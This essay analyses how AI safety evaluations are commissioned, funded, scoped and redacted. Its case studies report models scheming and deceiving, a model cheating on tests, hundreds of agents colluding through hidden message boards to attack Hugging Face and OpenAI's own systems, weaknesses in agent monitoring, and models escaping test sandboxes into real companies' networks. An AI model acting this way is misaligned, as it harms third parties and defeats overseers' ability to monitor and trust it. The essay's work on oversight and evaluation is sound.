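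The medical evidence is also thinnest on side effects, which are the closest comparison for the many tests of frontier models that look for harm. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on side effects. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harm, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That interval is compatible with a large bias, no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction.

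The score a developer wants depends on the test, whereas a factory owner always wants a low pollution reading. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a high score on FrontierMath, but a company about to release a model will usually want a low score on a test of bioweapons advice. To know which way to correct a result, a reader therefore needs to know both who paid and which result would have helped them.

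### Choosing the clean report

Selection can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hazard. An evaluator detects the hazard 70% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. The evaluator therefore reports no hazard in 30% of tests on a hazardous model and 95% of tests on a safe one.

Take first a developer that commissions one test and has to publish whatever it finds. The report is clean. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hazard is there anyway is

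(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.625 = 24%.

The report has cut the probability by about half.

Now let the developer commission five independent tests and publish one clean report, if it gets any. On a hazardous model, all five evaluators find the hazard with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%. The developer therefore gets at least one clean report 83% of the time. On a safe model it almost always gets one, since five false alarms have a probability of 0.05⁵, about 1 in 3 million. The calculation becomes

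(0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 1.00) = 0.415 / 0.915 = 45%.

The published text could be identical in both cases, but in the second it barely moves the reader's estimate from 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

| Independent tests commissioned | Chance of at least one clean report if the hazard is real | Probability of the hazard after one chosen clean report |
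|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% |

A developer can end up in the lower rows even if everyone involved believes they are only being careful. People naturally look for a mistake in the test after an alarming result, but not after a reassuring one. Suppose the developer accepts every clean report but orders a fresh test after every alarm, and publishes the second report if it is clean. A hazardous model then gets a clean report with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%, the same as with two tests. A reader who sees a clean report should put the probability that the model is hazardous at 34%.

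The same arithmetic can illustrate how payment might bias an evaluator. If a paying client made the evaluator more forgiving, so that it detected a real hazard 50% of the time instead of 70%, a single clean report would leave the probability of a hazard at 34%. In this example, that bias weakens a clean report about as much as giving the developer a second try.

These figures assume that the tests fail independently, which is unlikely if evaluators share software or overlook the same trick. If all five tests always gave the same answer, picking one to publish would do no harm and the probability of the hazard would return to 24%, but publishing the other four would add no information. With independent tests, five clean reports would reduce the probability to 0.3%, while one clean report and four alarms would raise it above 99.9%, and a reader who sees only one clean report cannot tell which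 of these happened.

If a developer runs only one test and publishes the result only if it is clean, a published report is exactly as strong evidence as it would be if publication were compulsory. When no report appears, a reader who knows that the test took place and that the developer publishes only clean reports can infer a 93% chance of a hazard (0.70 / 0.75), but a reader who does not know about the test learns nothing.

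Outsiders usually don't know how many evaluations go unpublished. The policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers its relationships with developers as well as its access to unreleased models, so nobody outside can count its tests and compare them with its reports. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, any participant could similarly withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. The four companies that METR names may have been the only participants, but readers can't tell from the report whether another joined and withdrew.

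### Evaluators have published bad news

Dependent evaluators do publish unfavourable findings. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests, and Anthropic printed the advice in the system card. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's tests, in a post that needed OpenAI's approval. METR also concluded from its pilot that agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

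These cases disprove the simplest version of the charge, that anyone who depends on a developer will tell the public only what the developer likes. They are also evidence of how the particular organizations behave. Apollo, for example, gave severe written advice to a company it had strong reasons to stay on good terms with.

Readers cannot tell from published reports how many unfavourable ones went unpublished. Suppose an evaluator has published six reports, four favourable and two unfavourable. If it published everything, a third of its reports were unfavourable. If it published every favourable report but only one in five unfavourable ones, there were probably about ten unfavourable reports, or 71% of a total of 14. The same six published reports are consistent with both cases. Publishing a seventh report, also unfavourable, would not help much to distinguish them, because it would raise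 the estimated unfavourable share in both.

Publishing a bad result is also better evidence of independence the more the result harms the developer. Anthropic published Apollo's advice about a version of Claude Opus 4 that it had already replaced, so the finding could help Anthropic by showing that testing had caught a problem in time. A report of the same fault in a model already on sale would be stronger evidence. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer because it concerned the final checkpoint. But the model's cheating on METR's tasks also made its time horizon unusable, and METR could hardly have explained its numbers without mentioning the cheating.

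A count of all the tests a developer commissioned over some period, with a note of what happened to each one, would be better evidence. Even a list of only the dates and evaluators would let readers work out which row of the table applied.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors, so that developers no longer choose their own evaluators. They suggest that each large AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the spending figures they used in July 2025, that came to between $10 million and $50 million. Even the lower figure is more than four times Open Philanthropy's grant to Apollo. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and an assessor that worked with a single company would have to rotate off after a set period.

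This resembles the first half of the Gujarat reform, which stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. The proposal does not include random assignment, back-checks or pay for accuracy. It does mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work, but reviewing a report is a weaker check than repeating the measurement. Gujarat's old system already required rotation, with a three-year limit, and at least a third of the "compliant" readings were still false.

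Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. With a generous fixed fee but no back-checks, an auditor could keep the fee and take a bribe as well. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, since lenient firms get rehired. In AI, the side payment could also be early access to the next model, a contract for monitoring software or a job. A fund that only handled the fees would not prevent any of these.

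Back-checks may even be easier for AI than for factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a stored model version stays the same. The fund could pick a fifth of all evaluations at random, without telling the first evaluator in advance which ones, and have a second evaluator repeat them on the same stored version. The second evaluator would need enough runs, because with ten runs each, one honest evaluator could easily report three successes and another six.

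Paying evaluators for accuracy would be riskier. The Gujarat scheme rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check, which worked because both sides measured the same chemicals with the same equipment. An AI evaluator that found a hazard through an unusual method would disagree with a back-checker that had missed it, and would lose money even though its finding was correct. Before cutting anyone's pay, the fund would have to send disagreements to someone who could examine the logs.

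The fund would also depend on the companies for access. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and for penalties against companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund has few penalties it can impose on its contributors, because they can stop contributing. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the trial.

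Even that power did not produce a complete set of reports. In each year of the trial, about 30% of the plants in the reform filed no audit, some because they claimed the rule did not apply to them. Honest auditors made the filed reports more accurate, but the share of plants that filed none was not significantly different from the share outside the reform. A pooled fund could do better at little cost by publishing a list of every evaluation it had paid for, though the list would not include tests that a developer bought privately.

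## What contracts let evaluators see and publish

An evaluator paid from a neutral fund would still have to sign a contract before seeing anything a developer keeps private. The contract sets the questions and dates in scope, the model versions and logs the evaluator may examine, and the employees it may interview. It also sets what the evaluator may publish. Usually the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer reads the draft and may redact parts of it. Only some contracts let the evaluator tell readers that material is missing.

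Evaluators who get broad access do not always get broad rights to publish. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI under two agreements that overlapped for about two weeks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the first. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators had six days on site and published 91 pages.

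Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe the second. They spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and could read the company's internal code. They found several weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public got only a broad summary.

The table compares these two agreements with an earlier one, which led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and a later one, Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, agreed in November 2026. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. The table takes the terms of the Apollo Research pilot from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which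 relays a TechCrunch report.

| | METR's review for Anthropic, 2025 | Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Monitoring pilot, 2026 | Apollo's pilot, announced November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's own draft report on sabotage risk | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour | How much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could evade the monitoring | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
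| Time | About ten weeks from first draft to publication | Six days on site | Three weeks | Four months |
| Models and records | Unredacted draft, an internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' messages; no use of the main model | Internal code, monitor settings, documentation | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints, for agreed models and periods |
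| Staff | METR could approach volunteers and others; it interviewed one | Nine researchers | About a dozen | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
| Developer's power over the text | Review before publication | Could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Could redact sensitive information | May limit the evidence that Apollo publishes |
| What the evaluator may reveal about limits | METR could comment publicly on the redactions | A statement on redactions at the front, and notes in the text | Could not independently disclose redactions | May explain the conditions and limits of its work |

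### Who decides what is in scope

OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The formal window opened on 26 June, but virtually every transcript the investigators read came from 7 July or later. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

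The exclusions matter more, because they included the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and the adequacy of its planned fixes were also out of scope. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said in a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was putting it right. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was one of the three investigators, so this criticism came from the evaluators' side.

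OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face also reports cutting the agents off that day, and the transcripts are consistent with this. That is a good reason to end a study of the Hugging Face attack there, but it does little to justify commissioning no outside study of what the agents did next. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period and draws on the outside assessment. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Readers can therefore compare an outside account of the attack on Hugging Face with the company's, but they have only the company's account of the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

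The monitoring pilot covered only the system as it existed on and before 21 July, which OpenAI was already changing while Rein and Kaufman examined it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified the fixes. The summary, published in October, is therefore good evidence that the July system had serious gaps but weak evidence about the system in place by then.

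METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 instead of building its own case from scratch. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about how well monitoring would reveal a misaligned model. A reviewer can find a weak step in a developer's argument fairly easily, but is less likely to think of a danger that the developer left out.

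### What six days allowed

OpenAI first invited the Hugging Face investigators for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after their first draft raised questions, and again on 15 and 16 August, after their second draft described gaps in the data.

Those extra days changed the report. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search tends to find agents that attacked and miss agents that only exchanged messages or refused to join. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for use of the main message board. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their account. "Our view of the incident changed in big ways," Ajeya Cotra of METR said of the six days, adding that they learned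 how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had held them to the original agreement, they would have published a less accurate report, possibly without knowing what was wrong with it.

Even with six days, three people reading 1,300 transcripts would each have had to get through about 72 a day, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators instead gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" because it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it summarized a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious.

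Wijk and colleagues thought that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation of so much data by hand in six days. Both points are probably right, and together they mean that the time limit affected the accuracy of the findings as well as their completeness.

The investigators also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances, though that question was outside the investigation's scope.

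### Documents, questions and interviews

METR's 2025 review shows how a right to ask follow-up questions can correct a developer's mistake. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that training had not rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less useful to a monitor. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

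Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. A large company can easily be wrong about its own training process, and an evaluator who is allowed to read only the finished document has no way to find out. Readers know about the correction because METR described it in an appendix. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers can see only the questions.

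METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. This is a good design because the company does not choose who is interviewed and may not know who spoke. But by publication METR had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, which is only mildly reassuring. METR could not check some things at all, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

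Reviewing a draft in several rounds can improve a report while hiding how flawed it was at first. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. METR gave both sets of counts. If it had given only the second, readers would not have known how much the developer's first draft needed correcting.

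### Redactions that readers can see

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its report. It asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The published report marks each redaction where it occurs. METR thought the redactions were reasonable on the whole but recommended that Anthropic summarize the removed information about differences between its models, and Anthropic did so. METR said the redactions of this information were the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

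With this disclosure, readers know where information is missing, what it generally concerns, and whether someone who has seen it thinks it matters. METR used similar methods in later reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, was also based on an unredacted copy. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

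The Hugging Face investigators had less freedom. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides looked for wording to describe each redaction. For example, a note in square brackets marks where OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The private report contained more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

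The investigators state on the front page that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". This wording allows for unmarked redactions that the investigators thought unimportant. It also covers only their own conclusions, so OpenAI could have removed a fact that mattered to some other question without making the statement false. The statement is still clever, because if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe it, the investigators would have had to word the statement differently. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, even if they never learned what it was.

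A developer's feedback can also change a report without any redaction. In response to OpenAI's other feedback on the draft, the investigators made corrections and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. METR said that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after Anthropic reviewed its 2025 text.

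In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system. That is a fair description of a private security test, but readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a trivial detail, an important qualification or nothing.

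Evaluators sometimes describe redactions after publishing a report. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked about redactions, and Lucas Sato of METR listed them in a forum comment: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none had affected METR's conclusions. This was helpful, but few readers of an evaluation will also read the comments under it.

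In METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot, the four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. One reader of the announcement pointed out that METR had also set itself a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. A right to object protects readers only if the evaluator is willing to use it. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

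### The embedded agreements of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, developers had begun to promise outsiders much more access. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in September. Both companies had some precedent for this. At Anthropic, according to METR, one of its staff members had already spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security.

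On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, which it connected to its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward and penalty).
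- Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests and what they miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the work as six weeks.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training to help find and correct faults. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is quite different from that of the other three. A firm that helps correct a model's faults during training is partly assessing its own work when it later reports on that model, and readers can interpret its reports more easily if it discloses this.

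OpenAI says it will give assessors the access each evaluation needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the people responsible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has sections on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and publication.

Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that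 independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concluded that they did not meet the September pledge. On the published terms he is right, because employees who study alignment do not normally need the company's approval for every colleague they talk to.

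In its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI promises not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may still withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. These exceptions could cover a great deal. For example, if a training method turned out to encourage deception, its details would be embarrassing, but OpenAI could honestly withhold them as a trade secret. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them.

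Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. If OpenAI refuses to provide a set of training records or an interview, Apollo should be able to tell readers that it reached its conclusion without them.

### Trade secrets, leaks and hazardous detail

Developers have real reasons for these limits. A training method may have been expensive to develop, and a rival could learn it from a single paragraph. The Straits Times reported that companies also fear an evaluator's employee could take what she has seen to a competitor, which is a reasonable worry when the same few hundred specialists move between evaluators and developers. Some details are also dangerous to disclose. A full description of how an agent could escape monitoring would help anyone who wanted to misuse one, and it might reach future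 models through their training data.

Evaluators have accepted many precautions in response. During the monitoring pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. In 2025, METR at first let only a small team see Anthropic's draft. METR also agreed that publishing the redacted details would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors, so evaluators do not always want more disclosure than developers do.

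These precautions address the risk of leaks while the evaluator is at work. They make it easier to justify letting an evaluator read the code, but they do not justify hiding that a published report is missing a passage. A competitor learns almost nothing from a note that "OpenAI removed a description of a training method here". Occasionally such a note could reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unannounced model. A general statement at the front of the report that material was removed, without saying where, would then protect the secret.

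Details of a weakness also become less hazardous once the developer has fixed it. The summary appeared on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended on 11 August. If OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses by then, the evaluators could probably have described some of them more fully, though a general technique might still work elsewhere. A contract can allow for this by giving the developer a fixed period to make repairs, after which the evaluator may publish.

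Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that safety assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. But the NTSB has legal powers, whereas METR was at OpenAI by invitation and could have lost its access by insisting on better terms.

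### Government testers

A government institute does not need the developer's fees, and its staff may be able to handle classified information, but it may still need the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. An institute with a voluntary agreement depends on the company for early access, as METR does. The company may also not report the results, as happened in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini.

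Government testers can also come under political pressure not to publish, which nonprofits usually don't face. Will Knight reported in *WIRED* in August 2025 on a red-teaming exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had helped organize at a security conference in October 2024. Over two days, participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, as well as shortcomings in NIST's own guidance for testing such systems. NIST prepared a report but did not publish it. According to people Knight spoke to, it was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

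That explanation relies on accounts from people close to the work, and an agency can have other reasons for shelving a report. But if it is correct, the findings could have stayed unpublished without a developer's objection. In government testing, therefore, either the company that supplied the model or the government that employs the testers may be able to block a report. Some government work has been published, including the UK AI Security Institute's account of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. A legal duty to publish, or at least to list every completed test, would protect readers better than the tester's status as a public body does.

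### The clause to look for first

The most informative single clause is the one that lets the evaluator state publicly, without the developer's approval, what limits it worked under and whether anything important was removed from its report. It matters most because it determines what a reader can infer from silence. Suppose developers remove something important from one report in five, and that an evaluator who is free to mention this does so nine times out of ten. If such an evaluator mentions no important redaction, the chance that there was one is

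(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.82 = 2.4%.

If the contract forbids the evaluator to mention redactions, the chance stays at 20%, however clean the report looks.

Scope arguably matters most, since a narrow scope probably hid more from the Hugging Face investigators than redaction did. But readers know the scope was narrow because OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators describe it. That allowed Shlegeris to point out the exclusions and readers to judge how much they mattered. A ban on changing the evaluator's conclusions would also be valuable, but outsiders could not check whether the developer had complied, and a developer could weaken a conclusion just by removing the evidence for it.

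The clause has two weaknesses. An evaluator cannot mention material it never knew existed, and one that hopes to be invited back may decide that a troubling redaction was unimportant. Requiring a statement in wording agreed beforehand, like the one at the front of the Hugging Face report, reduces the second problem. The evaluator can no longer easily avoid saying whether the redactions were important, and it would risk its reputation by making a false statement.

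METR and Redwood told readers of the monitoring pilot that they could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, so a careful reader knows to leave the estimate at 20%. If the contract had also forbidden that admission, readers would have had no reason to think the summary was less complete than a report whose writers could mention every redaction.

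## The misconfigured tests run by Irregular in 2026

Good contract terms cannot make a result reliable if the developer and the evaluator misunderstand the test they are running. In the first half of 2026, models took part in hacking exercises that Irregular had built. The instructions described the exercises as offline, but the machines had live internet access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google left the exercises and got into real organizations' systems. Most public attention went to these break-ins. But the developers had commissioned the tests to measure what their models could do, and a test that differs from its description may not have measured that.

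### What Irregular tests, and for whom

Before a developer releases a model, Irregular places it in a simulated company network and records how far it gets. Its clients include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ComplexDiscovery puts its reported valuation in September 2025 at $450 million. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the post-mortem Irregular published in August, describes running at least thousands of simulations before a deployment. They cover the model due for release, a baseline model, and often others. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check that every environment matches its description.

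The post-mortem focuses on one scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and did not notice that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the target's address inside the simulated network, and the model stayed there in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it went to the real company instead.

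The companies explain the open connection differently. OpenAI says Irregular meant to isolate the tests, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions a misconfiguration, but attributes it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically have internet access. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

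These explanations affect the results differently. The environment was wrong if Irregular had designed the scenarios to run offline, but the instructions were wrong if Irregular normally ran them online and the client assumed otherwise. Anthropic calls the text that told Claude it was offline "our evaluation prompt", so in its case Anthropic described the network and Irregular built it. Only the specification they agreed on, if they wrote one, could show which of them made the mistake.

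### Who told whom, and when

Anthropic discovered the incidents partly by luck. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Irregular had no part in that attack, but the news led Anthropic to search its own records. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the first two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

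The timeline below combines the companies' statements with press reports, including *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) and The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, which quotes Meta's promise of a full account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems during a test |
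| From April | Three other Claude models do the same, in six runs |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organizations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; it also notifies Google in late July |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
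| 4 August | OpenAI publishes one incident |
| 5 August | Meta confirms one incident and promises a "full retrospective" |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident, which it found in August, and revises its explanation of the others |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

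Anthropic's first incident came four months before Google's, but some press accounts get the order wrong. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the incidents in May, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Google's may have been the earliest.

Irregular notified OpenAI of the fault two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular, but the public had to wait until each developer chose to disclose it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt its incidents did not require disclosure. When Martin asked Irregular in early August whether the fault had affected any other clients, the firm would not say, although it had already notified Google. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality. Google was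 not publicly identified as an affected developer for another six weeks.

In the opening summary of its post-mortem, Irregular wrote that it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. Later in the post, Irregular accurately wrote that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who relied on the summary in August would have concluded that only three developers were involved.

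In the most detailed published count, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six runs, making up three incidents, in which a model got into real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then added the January incident, for a total of seven runs. The first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that set while assembling material for an outside review by METR, before METR had produced any findings.

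Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further case as serious as the four it knew about. OpenAI's August account relied on Irregular's investigation, which was still under way, so its count of one case is weaker evidence than Anthropic's count of four.

### One issue or several incidents

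Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". It repeated this when Google made its disclosure in September.

Anthropic's July post contradicts Irregular's description of a single scenario. Each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the clash of names. Irregular's description fits that incident and OpenAI's, and probably some of Google's, but not the other two that Anthropic reported. Google's case is also hard to reconcile with the post-mortem. Gemini alone got into three organizations, but the post-mortem mentions only two, the real company and, "in one particular instance", a second site with a similar name.

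The same fault, an open connection that the models had been told did not exist, affected four developers. The developers' own counts add up to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. The number of separate victims is unknown because models from different developers attacked the same domain.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects the harshest public criticism. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, and that Irregular was "using wordplay to obscure the deeper issue". Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called Irregular's postmortem "full of excuses". Irregular had argued that its logs were hard to monitor because the tests are full of legitimate attacks. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec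 replied that a testing firm should have solved that problem before it sold its services.

Woodward is right about the wordplay, and Anthropic's three scenarios are the best evidence for it. Some of his other charges are weaker. He saw a contradiction between Irregular's reference to a single issue and its remark that internet access was behind many incidents at several organizations, but that remark could include cases that did not involve Irregular, such as the attack on Hugging Face. He also objected that Irregular gave three incompatible reasons for the name clash: a human oversight, an obscure domain, and the constant creation of new domains. The first two are compatible, since a person is more likely to overlook an obscure domain. The third fits poorly, because Irregular describes the real domain as one its initial review had missed.

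The Record claims that Irregular does not say in its post whether the affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular states twice that they had. Woodward's complaint that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" goes slightly too far, because an outside reader can compare the claim of a single scenario with Anthropic's post. His criticism of the omissions is stronger, because Irregular's post gives no total, no dates for the incidents and no way to verify the repairs.

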